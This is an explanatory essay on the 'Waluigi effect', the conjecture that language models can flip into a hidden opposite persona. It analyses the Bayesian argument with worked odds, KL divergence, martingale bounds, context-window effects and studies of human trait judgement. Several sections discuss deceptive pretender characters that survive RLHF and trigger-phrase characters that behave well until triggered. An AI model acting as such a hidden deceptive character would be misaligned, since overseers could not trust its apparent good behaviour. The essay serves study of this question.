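# The Bayesian argument that one out-of-character act outweighs many compliant ones in a language model

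## What does the argument claim, and what is needed to follow it?

The Waluigi effect is a conjectured tendency of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to flip easily from the behavior their developers set up to its opposite. The best-known statement of the effect is Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023), posted on the online forum LessWrong. The name comes from Nintendo's Mario games, in which the hero Luigi has an evil counterpart, Waluigi.

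Part of Nardo's case is that one lapse is strong evidence that a character is only pretending to be well-behaved, while one good reply is only weak evidence that the character is sincere. A sincere character almost never misbehaves, but a pretender behaves well most of the time and misbehaves now and then. If a language model's predictions respond to evidence in this way, a single out-of-character sentence could change everything that follows it.

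### Prediction, context and characters

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, writes this as p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), the probability of the next token xᵢ given all the tokens before it, which are called the context. To generate text, a program draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. The model's output therefore becomes part of the context for its later output, just as the user's words do.

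*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how a developer can turn this loop into a simple chatbot by placing a preamble, which the user doesn't see, at the start of the context. The preamble introduces a helpful assistant and usually gives some sample dialogue, and the model then supplies the assistant's lines. Most developers also train the model further, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of replies that human raters prefer.

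The argument involves characters because a good guess about a text's author improves the prediction of the next word. Andreas illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. Three types of author, in equal numbers, write its articles, with one author per article. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small neural network to predict them, without labelling the authors. A linear readout of the network's internal state at the fifth token still identified the author's type with 98% accuracy on new articles. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type statements 89% of the time.

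Nardo's argument has the same structure as the example of the O-type author. An article that contains only A-type statements could come from an A-type author or, by chance, from an O-type one. A single statement that belongs only to the B set rules out the A-type author, but the O-type author remains possible whatever the article says.

Real text is much less tidy than this encyclopedia, and Andreas grants that real models infer a text's author less cleanly. But there is some evidence from outside the toy world. Andreas recounts a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. One unit came to track whether the reviewer was pleased, and when the researchers set that unit's value high or low, the mood of the generated reviews changed with it.

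Shanahan and colleagues add that the model need not start with a single author or character. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it for a while, then has it reveal the object. If the user regenerates that last answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well, because no object was ever fixed. In the same way, they suggest, the context leaves open a distribution of possible characters, and each new line narrows it. They take this picture from a September 2022 forum post by a writer called janus, who describes the model as a simulator and the characters as its simulacra. They leave open whether anything inside the network corresponds to a character. They also limit the account to base models, meaning models before any further training, and say it is unclear how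 such training affects the picture.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the argument to trained assistants. On their account, a model first learns to imitate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. They expect each training example to push the Assistant towards the sort of character who would give the example's reply to its request. In Nardo's argument, too, behaviour is evidence about character, but the model stays fixed and only the context grows, whereas training changes the model itself. Marks and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, say they are unsure how complete their account is.

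### The terms from probability

A *mixture* is a weighted sum of distributions. Suppose a husband and wife send unsigned holiday letters. She writes 70% of them, he writes 30%, and each letter has only one author. The distribution of their letters is then 0.7 times the distribution of hers plus 0.3 times the distribution of his. The weights apply to whole letters, so if the opening paragraph is in her style, a reader should think it more likely that the next paragraph will be too. A mixture over characters describes a language model's output in the same way, with characters in place of spouses.

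The *prior* is the probability of a hypothesis before any evidence is considered. If it rains on one day in five, the prior for rain tomorrow is 20%. In Nardo's argument, the important prior is the prior weight, α, which is the ill-behaved character's share of the mixture before the model reads any context.

*Odds* express a probability as a ratio, so a 20% chance of rain is odds of 1 to 4. To update the odds on new evidence, we multiply them by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. If a colleague arrives with a wet umbrella on 90% of rainy days and 3% of dry ones, the likelihood ratio of a wet umbrella is 30. Seeing the umbrella changes the odds of rain to 30 to 4 and raises the probability from 20% to about 88%. This kind of update is called "Bayesian".

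The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how fast such evidence accumulates. It is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio per observation when the observations come from the first of two distributions, and it is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. Its value depends on which distribution comes first. For example, one café customer always orders tea, and another orders tea 90% of the time and coffee otherwise. An observer watching the strict tea drinker gains about 0.15 bits of evidence a day for the right answer, because each order of tea is only slightly more probable from that customer than from the other. An observer watching the occasional coffee drinker learns little until the first coffee, but that order rules out the strict tea drinker, so the divergence in this direction is infinite.

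### Nardo's post

Nardo starts from a trick that users of language models had already found. A model answers factual questions better if the prompt first describes the answerer as smart, honest and helpful, because correct answers on the internet tend to come from people described that way. But the description is only more text, and the model may predict a continuation in which it is false. If a prompt describes someone with an IQ of 9,000, the passage most likely comes from bad fiction, where geniuses make foolish mistakes. Adding a sentence to confirm the description doesn't help, because that sentence could also be false.

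So a description narrows the possible characters but leaves more than one. Nardo's main example is a chatbot whose prompt is meant to make it hate croissants. In the prompt, a short scripted conversation, Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants and loves bacon and eggs, and Bob agrees with patriotic enthusiasm. The chatbot then plays Bob. This Bob could mean what he says. Nardo calls that version the "luigi", and he is an example of a *compliant character*, one that behaves as intended because that is its nature. Bob could also be a croissant lover who lives under a tyranny that dictates what people eat for breakfast, and who is telling the authorities what they want to hear. That version is the "waluigi", or *hidden character*, which usually behaves as intended but is disposed to do the opposite. On Nardo's account, both contribute to the model's next prediction, each in proportion to its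 prior multiplied by the probability that it would have produced the script. This is Bayes' rule again, though Nardo says only that the updating is "roughly" Bayesian.

The post makes three claims about this pair. The formal definition of the Waluigi effect includes only the claim about elicitation, which is that after developers train a model to satisfy a desirable property, it becomes easier to elicit the exact opposite of that property.

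Nardo then argues that if Bob ever says he likes croissants, this permanently removes the sincere croissant-hater from the mixture, since that character would never say so. Nothing Bob says can remove the pretender, because the pretender says whatever the sincere Bob would say. Nardo links this to the asymmetry of the KL divergence, and the two café customers illustrate the connection.

Nardo then reasons that if a deviant act can come at any moment, and no compliant act ever removes the hidden character, a long enough conversation should end with the hidden character in charge. Nardo labels this a tentative conjecture, calls the hidden characters "attractor states", and cites the erratic conduct of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023 as support. Less than three weeks later, in *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, Nardo recast the argument as a toy model with two characters and conceded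 that a conversation can get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one phrase endlessly.

People often conflate the claims. The forum's reference entry, *Waluigi Effect*, last edited by Steven Byrnes in July 2023, omits training from the definition and describes a chatbot that users can easily prompt into an opposite personality. But either claim could be true without the other. If the hidden character had a prior weight of one in a billion, a deviant act might still be strong evidence against the compliant character, but hardly any conversation would contain one that came from the hidden character. Training a property into a model might also make its opposite easier to elicit, even if the model recovers from every lapse within a sentence or two.

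### Why there would be a hidden opposite

The evidence argument works only if a hidden character has appreciable weight. Nardo gives three reasons to expect such a character and regards them as three forms of one explanation.

One claim is that rules tend to appear in text near their violation. A reader who finds a forum rule against discussing pink elephants will suspect that somebody there has been discussing them or soon will. A novel that opens with Bob professing his opposition to croissants is probably not about a man who keeps avoiding them. Nardo supports this claim about the frequency of events in the training text with examples but no counts. Plenty of text, such as instruction manuals and professional correspondence, is full of rules that people go on to follow. The relevant frequency is also narrower than the post suggests. It is how often somebody in a text who professes a rule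 and keeps it for a while turns out to be a secret rule-breaker.

Another reason is that a character takes a lot of describing and its reversal takes very little. Nardo pictures a character as a list of traits, each with a number attached: politeness at +0.8, say, and deceitfulness at −0.2. The concepts of politeness and deceit carry nearly all the complexity, and the signs carry almost none. Once training or a prompt has done the work of locating a particular character, flipping the signs costs a few bits more. Nardo first measures this cost by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would generate a thing, and then proposes a better measure, "semiotic complexity", defined as S(X) = −log₂ P(X), where P(X) is the model's prior for the character X. A later contribution to the forum, from September 2023, combined the two remarks into one line:

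S(waluigi | luigi) ≪ S(waluigi)

The inequality means that it takes far fewer bits to specify the hidden character once the compliant one has been specified. To take invented numbers, a secret croissant-lover might have a probability of one in a million in a model with no prompt, which is about 20 bits, and one in eight after Alice and Bob's conversation, which is 3 bits. "Given luigi" has to mean that a prompt or training has specified the luigi, not that the speaker really is the luigi, because the waluigi would then have a probability of zero. The inequality compares the hidden character only with itself, before and after, so the compliant character may still be more likely. If the croissant-lover has a probability of one in eight, the sincere Bob could have the other seven eighths.

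The remaining reason is that stories usually have antagonists, who are often the hero's opposite. In *101 Dalmatians*, the kind, dog-loving couple Roger and Anita make it almost certain that someone like Cruella de Vil will appear. As it stands, this is the weakest of the three reasons, because Cruella is a separate character, not Anita's hidden nature. The argument requires a plot in which a friendly character turns out to have been a villain from the start, and the forum's reference entry does list that trope, "Evil All Along", among the causes. The sign-flipping argument has a similar gap. An opposite takes few extra bits to describe, but the first line of the script would have ruled out a Bob who openly loved croissants. Only an opposite who also pretends fits the script, and describing the pretence takes some bits too.

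Nardo extends the argument from prompts to RLHF. Human raters penalise bad replies, so training removes characters who misbehave openly, but a deceptive character who always gives good replies earns the same reward as a sincere one. One reader objected in the comments that equal reward gives the deceptive character no advantage over the sincere one, and asked what would strengthen it. Nardo's point and the objection can both be right. Suppose that before training the sincere character has 30% of the weight, the deceptive one 3%, and openly bad characters the remaining 67%. If training removes the openly bad characters and the remaining weights are rescaled, the deceptive character's share triples to about 9%, but the sincere character is still ten times as likely. The model's opposite behaviour might well be easier to draw out than before, in the sense of Nardo's definition, without the model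 becoming any less likely to be sincere when it behaves well.

These reasons all concern only the prior weight α. How far one deviant act moves the odds between the two characters depends instead on how often each commits such an act. The reasons also don't show whether the shift lasts once compliant text starts to accumulate again, or whether real models are close enough to a mixture over characters, with roughly Bayesian updating, for the calculation to apply to them.

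## Why would one deviant act outweigh many compliant ones?

Two rates determine how far one act moves the odds between the two characters. An act is one unit of output, such as a sentence or a whole reply. It is deviant if it departs from the intended behaviour and compliant if it fits. The *slip rate*, c, is the chance that the compliant character commits a deviant act on a given occasion. The *reveal rate*, h, is the chance that the hidden character does. For a pretender, h is larger than c but usually well below one half.

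Nardo gives no figures for these rates in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the sincere Bob, who hates croissants, praises them in one sentence out of 1,000, as a joke or by mistake. The Bob who secretly loves them reveals it in one sentence out of 10. Then c is 0.001 and h is 0.1.

### The odds after each act

A sentence in praise of croissants is 100 times as probable from the secret croissant-lover as from the sincere Bob, so it multiplies the odds on the secret croissant-lover by 100. Any other sentence has a probability of 0.9 from the pretender and 0.999 from the sincere Bob. It multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.999, or about 0.90, which takes only a tenth off them. In general:

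- a deviant act multiplies the odds for the hidden character by h/c
- a compliant act multiplies them by (1 − h)/(1 − c)

If both rates stay fixed and each character's acts are independent of one another, these factors simply multiply. After d deviant acts and n compliant ones, the odds for the hidden character are

α/(1 − α) × (h/c)^d × ((1 − h)/(1 − c))^n

where α is the hidden character's prior weight. The order of the acts makes no difference.

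The *exchange rate* is the number of compliant acts whose combined evidence cancels that of one deviant act. To find it, we set d to 1, choose n so that the last two factors multiply to 1, and take logarithms:

n = ln(h/c) / ln((1 − c)/(1 − h))

For the two Bobs this is 4.61 divided by 0.104, or about 44. Other rates give quite different answers.

| Slip rate (c) | Reveal rate (h) | Effect of a deviant act on the odds | Effect of a compliant act on the odds | Exchange rate |
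|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5 | × 500 | × 0.50 | about 9 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | × 100 | × 0.90 | about 44 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | × 10 | × 0.99 | about 254 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | × 2 | × 0.95 | about 13 |

A deviant act counts against the compliant character by a factor of h/c, which has no upper limit because it doubles each time the slip rate c is halved. A compliant act can favour that character by a factor of at most 1/(1 − h), or 1.11 when h is 0.1, because the character can't behave well more than 100% of the time. Making the compliant character more reliable therefore makes each lapse stronger evidence against it, but adds almost nothing to the value of its good behaviour as evidence.

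The exchange rate is higher for a better mimic, as the first three rows show, because its good behaviour is harder to tell from the real thing. As h falls towards c, the rate approaches a ceiling of (1 − c)/c, or 999 when c is 0.001. But each lapse by a better mimic is also less informative, multiplying the odds by only 10 when h is 0.01, compared with 100 when h is 0.1. A lapse can therefore be weak evidence even when the exchange rate is high, because the rate only measures its strength relative to a compliant act, which can be weaker still.

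A compliant act can also outweigh a deviant one. If h is larger than c, the exchange rate is above one exactly when c + h is less than 1, which means the compliant character breaks character less often than the hidden character keeps up its pretence. A reliable assistant paired with a skilled liar easily meets this condition.

The result also depends on whether we count sentences or whole replies. A compliant sentence is weak evidence, but sentences add up quickly. If each of Bob's replies is ten sentences long, a reply without a lapse cuts the odds that Bob is a pretender to about 35% of their previous value, and four or five such replies cancel one deviant sentence.

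If c is zero, a deviant act multiplies the odds by infinity, and the exchange rate is infinite too. Nardo's claim that the sincere Bob vanishes for good needs c to be zero, because no later evidence can raise a probability from zero. But the only reason Nardo gives in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* is that such praise is "implausible" for the sincere Bob, which makes c small but not zero. The exchange rate is then finite, and it grows very slowly as c shrinks because the formula contains the logarithm of c. If the sincere Bob praised croissants in only one sentence per million, the exchange rate would rise from 44 to about 109, and many conversations contain 109 sentences.

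### The effect of the prior weight and the record so far

A deviant act can outweigh dozens of compliant ones and still leave the hidden character unlikely. Suppose the secret croissant-lover has a prior probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. If Bob's first sentence praises croissants, the odds become 100 to 99 and the probability rises to about 50%. If he first writes 50 compliant sentences, they reduce the odds to about 1 to 18,000, and the same lapse then raises the probability to only about 0.5%. A second lapse raises it to about 35% and a third to about 98%.

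The first lapse has so little effect here because a pretender with a reveal rate of 0.1 would lapse about five times in 51 sentences on average. One lapse is fewer than we should expect from him but more than we should expect from the sincere Bob, and the whole record is slightly more probable if Bob is sincere. When the lapse comes in the first sentence, its effect depends heavily on the rates. For the four pairs of rates in the table, it raises the probability of the hidden character from 1% to about 83%, 50%, 9% and 2%.

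The argument so far assumes that the pretender is equally likely to lapse on every occasion. One commenter under *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* suggests that training will already have eliminated characters who misbehave half the time, and that the hidden characters that remain are deceptive from the start, each with its own trigger phrase. Without that phrase, such a character might behave exactly like the sincere one. Good behaviour on ordinary occasions would then be no evidence for either character, and no amount of it could outweigh a lapse.

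This version makes the asymmetry as large as possible, but it also divides up the prior weight. Suppose 100 characters equally share a hidden weight of 1%, and each has a different trigger phrase. Any one phrase can then trigger only a character with a weight of 0.01%. If that character misbehaves 90% of the time when its phrase appears, and every other character does so one time in 1,000, a deviant reply raises the triggered character's probability to only about 8%.

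The rates also assume that nobody asked Bob for the deviant sentence, because a request would give the sincere Bob a reason to write it and so raise c.

### The asymmetry of the KL divergence

The KL divergence, to which Nardo links the argument, averages the evidence over all of a character's acts, while the argument itself depends on a single rare act. With c at 0.001 and h at 0.1, the average evidence per act is

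- h ln(h/c) + (1 − h) ln((1 − h)/(1 − c)) ≈ 0.37 nats in favour of the hidden character, if that character is writing
- (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − h)) + c ln(c/h) ≈ 0.10 nats in favour of the compliant character, if that character is writing

A nat is the unit of evidence for natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.

So although a single deviant act is worth 44 compliant ones, evidence accumulates only a little under four times as fast when the hidden character is writing. The gap is smaller on average because the pretender commits nine compliant acts for every deviant one, and these offset some of the 4.61 nats that the deviant act contributes. When c is 0.05 and h is 0.1, the two averages are nearly equal, at about 0.021 and 0.017 nats, even though a deviant act is still worth 13 compliant ones.

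The evidence also arrives unevenly. At the average of 0.37 nats per act, about 13 acts by the pretender should be enough to turn even odds into 99 to 1 in its favour. But the pretender has about a 25% chance of getting through 13 acts without a lapse, and the odds would then be almost four to one in favour of the sincere character, even though the pretender is writing.

Nardo's claim more closely matches the maximum evidence that a single act can provide in each direction. For the two Bobs, this is 4.61 nats towards the hidden character and 0.104 nats towards the compliant one. The exchange rate is the first number divided by the second. Another comment under *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* describes the asymmetry similarly, saying that the weight of the sincere characters can grow only very slowly, while that of the pretender can jump to 100% in a single token. However, the jump stops short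 of 100% if the slip rate is above zero.

### Diagnostic acts in human judgement

To explain the behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Nardo writes that "Polite people are always polite; rude people are sometimes rude and sometimes polite." Social psychologists had found decades earlier that people reason along these lines. They call an act *diagnostic* of a trait if observers treat it as good evidence of that trait.

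*Evolutionary Influences on Attribution and Affect* (2017) summarises the theory that Reeder and Brewer published in 1979. On this theory, observers confidently conclude that someone they see acting dishonestly is dishonest, but they are less sure that someone they see acting honestly is honest, because dishonest people also act honestly when it suits them. The pattern reverses for abilities. Someone who slam-dunks a basketball must be able to do it, but a failed attempt shows little, since even Michael Jordan sometimes missed.

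The two-character calculation produces this reversal with no extra assumptions. Suppose a player who can dunk succeeds on half of all attempts, and one who can't succeeds by luck once in 1,000. These are the rates in the first row of the table, with the dunk in place of the deviant act, so one dunk cancels about nine misses. An act doesn't have to be bad to carry this much weight. A dunk does so because it is very rare among players who can't dunk, just as praise for croissants is very rare from someone who hates them.

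Later experiments tested people's expectations directly. *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* (Rusconi, Sacchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a study in which Reeder and colleagues asked how people would act if rewarded for acting out of character. Participants thought a very dishonest person was more likely to try to act very honestly than a very honest person was to try to act very dishonestly. They also thought a very intelligent person was better able to pass for a very unintelligent one than the other way round. In 1987, Skowronski and Carlston asked how likely honest, dishonest, intelligent and stupid people were to act out of character, and found a similar reversal between morality and ability. In an experiment by Trafimow and Schneider, most participants described a person as dishonest after a single dishonest act.

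Mende-Siedlecki, Baron and Todorov, in *Diagnostic value underlies asymmetric updating of impressions*, argue that people give more weight to very immoral and very skilful acts because they believe such acts are rare. Ziegler, McCaughey and Fiedler (2026), in *Flexible diagnosticity in person impression formation*, also use likelihoods to analyse diagnosticity, or how much an act reveals about a person.

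Bayes' rule explains why frequency should matter. Before Bob's next sentence, an observer gives the secret croissant-lover a probability of 1%. The observer's possible estimates after the sentence, weighted by how likely each is, must average 1%. Otherwise, the observer would already have a reason to change the estimate. With c at 0.001 and h at 0.1, a lapse has an overall probability of about 0.2% and would raise the estimate to about 50%. A compliant sentence has a probability of about 99.8% and would lower it to about 0.9%. A lapse is about 500 times as rare as a compliant sentence, so it changes the estimate by about 500 times as much. These two ratios are exactly equal when there are only two kinds of act.

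With more kinds of act, a rare act is strong evidence only if it is much rarer from one character than from the other. If both Bobs quote Latin once in 1,000 sentences, a Latin quotation is as rare as the sincere Bob's praise for croissants, but it gives no evidence of which Bob is speaking.

When people judge an act, they may consider more than how common it is. In an experiment reported in *Evolutionary Influences on Attribution and Affect*, participants were given 32 short descriptions of someone's behaviour and rated the person more extremely for behaviour related to morality than for behaviour related to ability. The paper's explanation is that dishonesty and disloyalty can seriously harm an observer, while another person's athletic skill usually can't. The risk of harm gives an observer good reason to be more careful, but it doesn't change the likelihood ratio.

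Politeness, the trait in Nardo's example, is an awkward case for the human comparison. Reeder and Brewer's theory separates traits such as honesty and loyalty from traits such as kindness and friendliness. Observers don't treat a single act in either direction as diagnostic of kindness or friendliness, because a bad mood or provocation could explain it. *Evolutionary Influences on Attribution and Affect* lists a rude response to a simple question among the non-diagnostic acts. Friendly people are sometimes rude, so c is not close to zero and h/c is modest. If the same is true of the characters a language model has learned from human writing, one rude reply should count for much less than one lie.

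Rusconi and colleagues also found conditions in which the usual asymmetry should reverse. They asked 48 Italian students how likely people with various moderate traits were to act out of character, then ran further studies with frequency ratings, concrete acts and American participants. Participants thought a fair person was more likely to behave unfairly than an unfair person was to behave fairly. These two probabilities are c and 1 − h, and if c is larger, the exchange rate is below one. For example, if fair people act unfairly 30% of the time and unfair people act fairly 20% of the time, one unfair act cancels only about 0.8 of a fair one. An earlier experiment by Wojciszke and colleagues, which they describe, is consistent with this. Bad acts outweighed good ones when the acts were extreme, such as causing an accident and running away, but not when they were moderate, such as pushing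 to the front of a long queue.

Another attempt to reproduce the asymmetries failed. In *Judgments of warmth and competence in a computerized paradigm*, Jørgensen, Bäckström and Björklund (2017) told 72 students about ten things that each of eight fictional neighbours had done. After each act, the students rated the neighbour's warmth from 0 to 100. By the end, ratings had risen about 19 points for neighbours who mostly acted warmly and fallen about 22 for those who mostly acted coldly, a difference that could easily be chance. When the students predicted what the neighbours would do next, past warm behaviour influenced them more than past cold behaviour. A second experiment, with 96 students and acts that showed competence or incompetence, found no significant tendency for competent acts to count more than incompetent ones.

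These results count against any general rule that bad acts outweigh good ones. They are less of a problem for the two-character calculation, because the experiment used everyday behaviour. One "fairly cold" neighbour arrived late to an important meeting and falsely blamed the bus. Reeder and Brewer's theory predicts that people will weigh a lie heavily, but plenty of warm people tell lies like this one. The mostly warm neighbours never did anything worse than "fairly cold", so the students never saw one of them do something that a friendly person would almost never do.

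## Is a flip to the hidden character inevitable or permanent?

A single lapse can move the odds a long way without settling how a long conversation ends. Nardo's answer in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* is the conjecture that hidden characters are "attractor states" of the model. In the theory of systems that change over time, an attractor is a state that a system moves towards and then stays in. Nardo argues for the conjecture in steps:

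1. Some acts, such as declaring a love of croissants or joining a rebellion, are likely from the hidden character and very unlikely from the compliant one.
2. The chatbot starts as a mixture of the two, so whatever is likely from the hidden character is somewhat likely from the chatbot.
3. Such an act would remove the compliant character permanently, while no compliant act can remove the hidden one.
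4. The chatbot will therefore flip eventually, and a single line of dialogue is enough to make it do so.

In the comments, Nardo wondered whether "attractor" was the right word. Another reader suggested calling the hidden characters stable equilibria, like a ball at the bottom of a bowl, and the compliant ones unstable equilibria, like a ball balanced on a hilltop. Both descriptions imply that a flip is inevitable and permanent, but these two claims need separate arguments.

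### The chance of ever flipping

One commenter objected that a chance of flipping at every step, with no way back, doesn't guarantee a flip unless the compliant character has zero prior weight. Another commenter gave an example in which the compliant character always writes A, the hidden character writes A or B equally often, and each has a prior probability of one half.

The first output is then B with a probability of 1/4. If it is A, the hidden character's probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the chance of a B on the second output is only 1/6. After further A's, the chance falls to 1/10, then 1/18, and roughly halves each time from there. The chance of avoiding B at every step is

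3/4 × 5/6 × 9/10 × 17/18 × …

After two, three and four outputs this product is 5/8, 9/16 and 17/32, and it approaches 1/2. So the chance of ever seeing a B is 50%, even if the text never ends. An endless series of chances makes an event certain only if the chances add up to infinity. A constant 1% chance per output would add up to infinity, but the chances in this example add up to only about 0.63.

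A simpler procedure gives the same answer. Suppose a program tosses a coin to choose one of the characters, which then writes the whole text. Half of the texts will consist only of A's, and practically all the others will contain a B. The language model never chooses a character, but it gives every possible text the same probability as this program does, because the product of its successive predictions is the mixture's probability for the whole text.

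This reasoning applies to any prior and any pattern of lapses. If the compliant character never lapses, a deviant act can occur only in the share α of texts that belong to the hidden character, so the chance of a flip is at most α. If the hidden character behaves perfectly for 1,000 sentences before its first lapse, the flip comes later but is no more likely. Another commenter suggested that evidence of sincerity might become harder to find as a conversation goes on, leaving the compliant character's probability at, say, 80%. Even then, the remaining chance of a flip would be at most 20%.

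The hidden character's posterior probability (its probability given the evidence so far) is a *martingale*, which means that its expected next value equals its present value. At the first step of the example, it has a 3/4 chance of falling from 1/2 to 1/3 and a 1/4 chance of rising to 1, so its expected value is still 1/2. The rare large jumps balance the many small falls, so the model doesn't drift towards the hidden character.

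If the compliant character is writing, the probability that the odds on the hidden character ever rise K-fold is at most 1/K. This follows from Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939 for non-negative martingales. The odds are a martingale here because each new act multiplies them by 1 on average. For example, the sincere Bob, with a slip rate of 0.001, has one chance in 1,000 of multiplying the odds by 100 and 999 chances in 1,000 of multiplying them by 0.9/0.999, so the average multiplier is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.

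If the secret croissant-lover has a prior probability of 1%, the odds have to rise 99-fold to become even. At most about 1% of the sincere Bob's conversations will ever reach that point, even if they never end. For these rates, the true figure is about 0.2%.

With a slip rate above zero, some deviant act will eventually occur. The sincere Bob praises croissants about once in every 1,000 sentences, but his lapses are usually too far apart to resemble the pretender's, and the odds that he is sincere recover between them. If both rates stay fixed and the model conditions on the whole conversation, a share α of conversations settle on the hidden character and the rest on the compliant one.

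One reader questioned whether the mixture has to include a character who stays compliant forever. A model could instead learn how likely a character is to change at each point in a text. If every sincere Bob had a 1 in 10,000 chance per sentence of coming to love croissants, and none ever changed back, every Bob would eventually love them. A flip would then be inevitable because of how often characters change in the training text, not because good behaviour is weak evidence.

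### What happens when old text drops out

Several commenters defended the conjecture by pointing out that a language model can't accumulate evidence forever. It can read only a limited number of tokens at once, and this limit is called its context window. Nardo writes in *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* that once the window is full, each step adds a token at the end and deletes one from the beginning. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had a window of 2,048 tokens, and nothing earlier could affect its next prediction.

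One commenter applied this to the A/B example, with a window of ten outputs. Ten A's in a row reduce the hidden character's probability to 1/1025, but an eleventh can't reduce it further, because the first A has dropped out of the window. The chance of a B therefore stays at 1/2050 per output. About half of all texts contain a B within the first ten outputs. In the rest, the first B takes another 2,050 outputs on average, but it always comes eventually. The commenter also assumed that the hidden character writes only B's after its first, since it has no reason to keep pretending. The window then always contains a B, so the compliant character can't return.

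A flip to the hidden character is permanent only if that character stops pretending after it has revealed itself. Nardo's toy model in *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* assumes this, because its hidden character writes only unfriendly tokens as long as the window contains one. Suppose instead that the hidden character goes on writing A and B equally often. It will eventually write ten A's in a row, which takes 2,046 outputs on average. The window will then contain no B, and the hidden character's probability will fall from 1 back to 1/1025. Limited memory therefore makes flips inevitable in both directions. The model keeps switching between the two conditions forever and spends about half its time in each, as the even prior would suggest.

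The wait also depends heavily on the window's size. The following table gives the average number of sentences before the first lapse, assuming that the hidden character has a prior weight of 1%, the compliant character never lapses, and the window is already full of compliant text.

| Reveal rate (h) | Window of 100 sentences | Window of 1,000 sentences | Window of 10,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
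| 0.1 | 37 million | over 10^48 | over 10^460 |
| 0.01 | 27,000 | 230 million | over 10^47 |
| 0.001 | 110,000 | 270,000 | 2.2 billion |

At about 20 tokens per sentence, GPT-3's window held roughly 100 sentences, while a window of 200,000 tokens, which is no longer unusual, holds about 10,000. A longer window helps least against a patient pretender, because even 1,000 sentences of good behaviour are only weak evidence against it. But a patient pretender also rarely lapses. With a prior weight α of 1%, no constant reveal rate brings the average wait for a flip below about 270 times the length of the window, or 2.7 million sentences for a window of 10,000. Most conversations end long before the window is full, so limited memory doesn't affect them, and their chance of a flip is still at most α.

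In 2023, one commenter recalled hidden characters emerging sooner than the size of GPT-3's context window could explain. Another replied that they had never seen this happen and suspected that the early examples were cherry-picked.

These waits assume that text has no influence once it leaves the window. But some applications replace old messages with a summary, which may preserve the fact that the assistant has behaved well. Many also keep the developer's preamble and delete later text instead. The preamble sets the hidden character's prior weight, so that weight would change if the preamble did drop out. It could fall as well as rise, because the preamble may have suggested the hidden character.

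The calculation also assumes that the model uses all the evidence in the window. One commenter argued that an imperfect model would track many small updates less well than one large one. Suppose a model responded correctly to lapses but ignored the evidence from compliant sentences. A secret croissant-lover with a weight of 1% and a reveal rate of 0.1 would then have a 0.1% chance of revealing himself in every sentence, and would do so after about 1,000 sentences on average, however long the window was. This defence of the conjecture holds for long contexts, but it depends on how closely real models follow Bayes' rule.

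Nardo agreed with the commenters that a limited context window favours hidden characters, but conceded that "the waluigi transitions aren't inevitable". Hidden characters are only "approximately-absorbing": a conversation that enters one is unlikely to leave, and a compliant character can fall into other states of the same kind. *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* gives the example of a page of 2,048 zeros. The next token is almost certainly another zero, and once the model adds it and the first zero drops out, the page is the same as before. Even after 5,000 zeros, the page still holds only 2,048 of them, so a different token is no more likely than it was at the start.

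Nardo adds that hidden characters are not the most likely of these traps. If conversations never leave a trap, each can enter only one, so the other traps reduce how many end with the hidden character. For example, if endless repetition were nine times as likely as a flip at every step, 90% of conversations would end in repetition and 10% with the hidden character.

### Whether the model can return

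If the compliant character's slip rate is above zero, enough compliant text will cancel a lapse. A model continuing on its own has to write that text itself. As long as both characters' lapse rates stay fixed and no text drops out of the context, the martingale property implies that the share of continuations that settle back on the compliant character equals that character's probability just after the lapse.

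Whether a flip lasts depends on how convincing the evidence for the hidden character is. In the example of the two Bobs, where the secret croissant-lover has a prior weight of 1%, about half of all continuations return to the sincere Bob for good after a lapse in the first sentence. If the lapse comes after 50 compliant sentences, about 99.5% do. After a third lapse in that longer conversation, only about 2% do.

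A real model's mixture would also contain more than two characters. One commenter pointed out that stories are full of good people who only seem bad, such as Captain Renault in *Casablanca*. Nardo accepted that some compliant characters might only be pretending to have turned bad, but guessed that they have little weight in the mixture. Nardo also thought that they would be little help to a developer, because to keep pretending they would have to give the answers that the developer wanted to prevent.

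Characters can also reform. Another commenter thought that fiction has fewer characters who go from good to bad and back to good than characters who go from bad to good. On this view, a return to good behavior follows the rarer plot while the good beginning is still in the context window, so it should become more likely once that beginning drops out. Limited memory would then help the compliant character come back, whereas in the earlier argument it helped the hidden character emerge.

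If characters can change in both directions, neither state is permanent. Suppose a sincere Bob turns into an open rebel once in 10,000 sentences on average, and a rebel reforms once in 1,000 sentences. Over a very long conversation, the rebel will be speaking about 9% of the time. If rebels reformed only once in 100,000 sentences, the rebel would be speaking about 91% of the time. The result depends on the ratio of the two rates, and Nardo gives no estimate of either.

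Longer context windows may make a flip less likely but also make it last longer. Nardo argues in *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* that a short window contains little evidence, so the model is uncertain about who is writing. A long window can contain so much evidence for one character that the model gives almost no probability to out-of-character text. This applies to either character, so a long record of good behaviour should also be hard to overturn.

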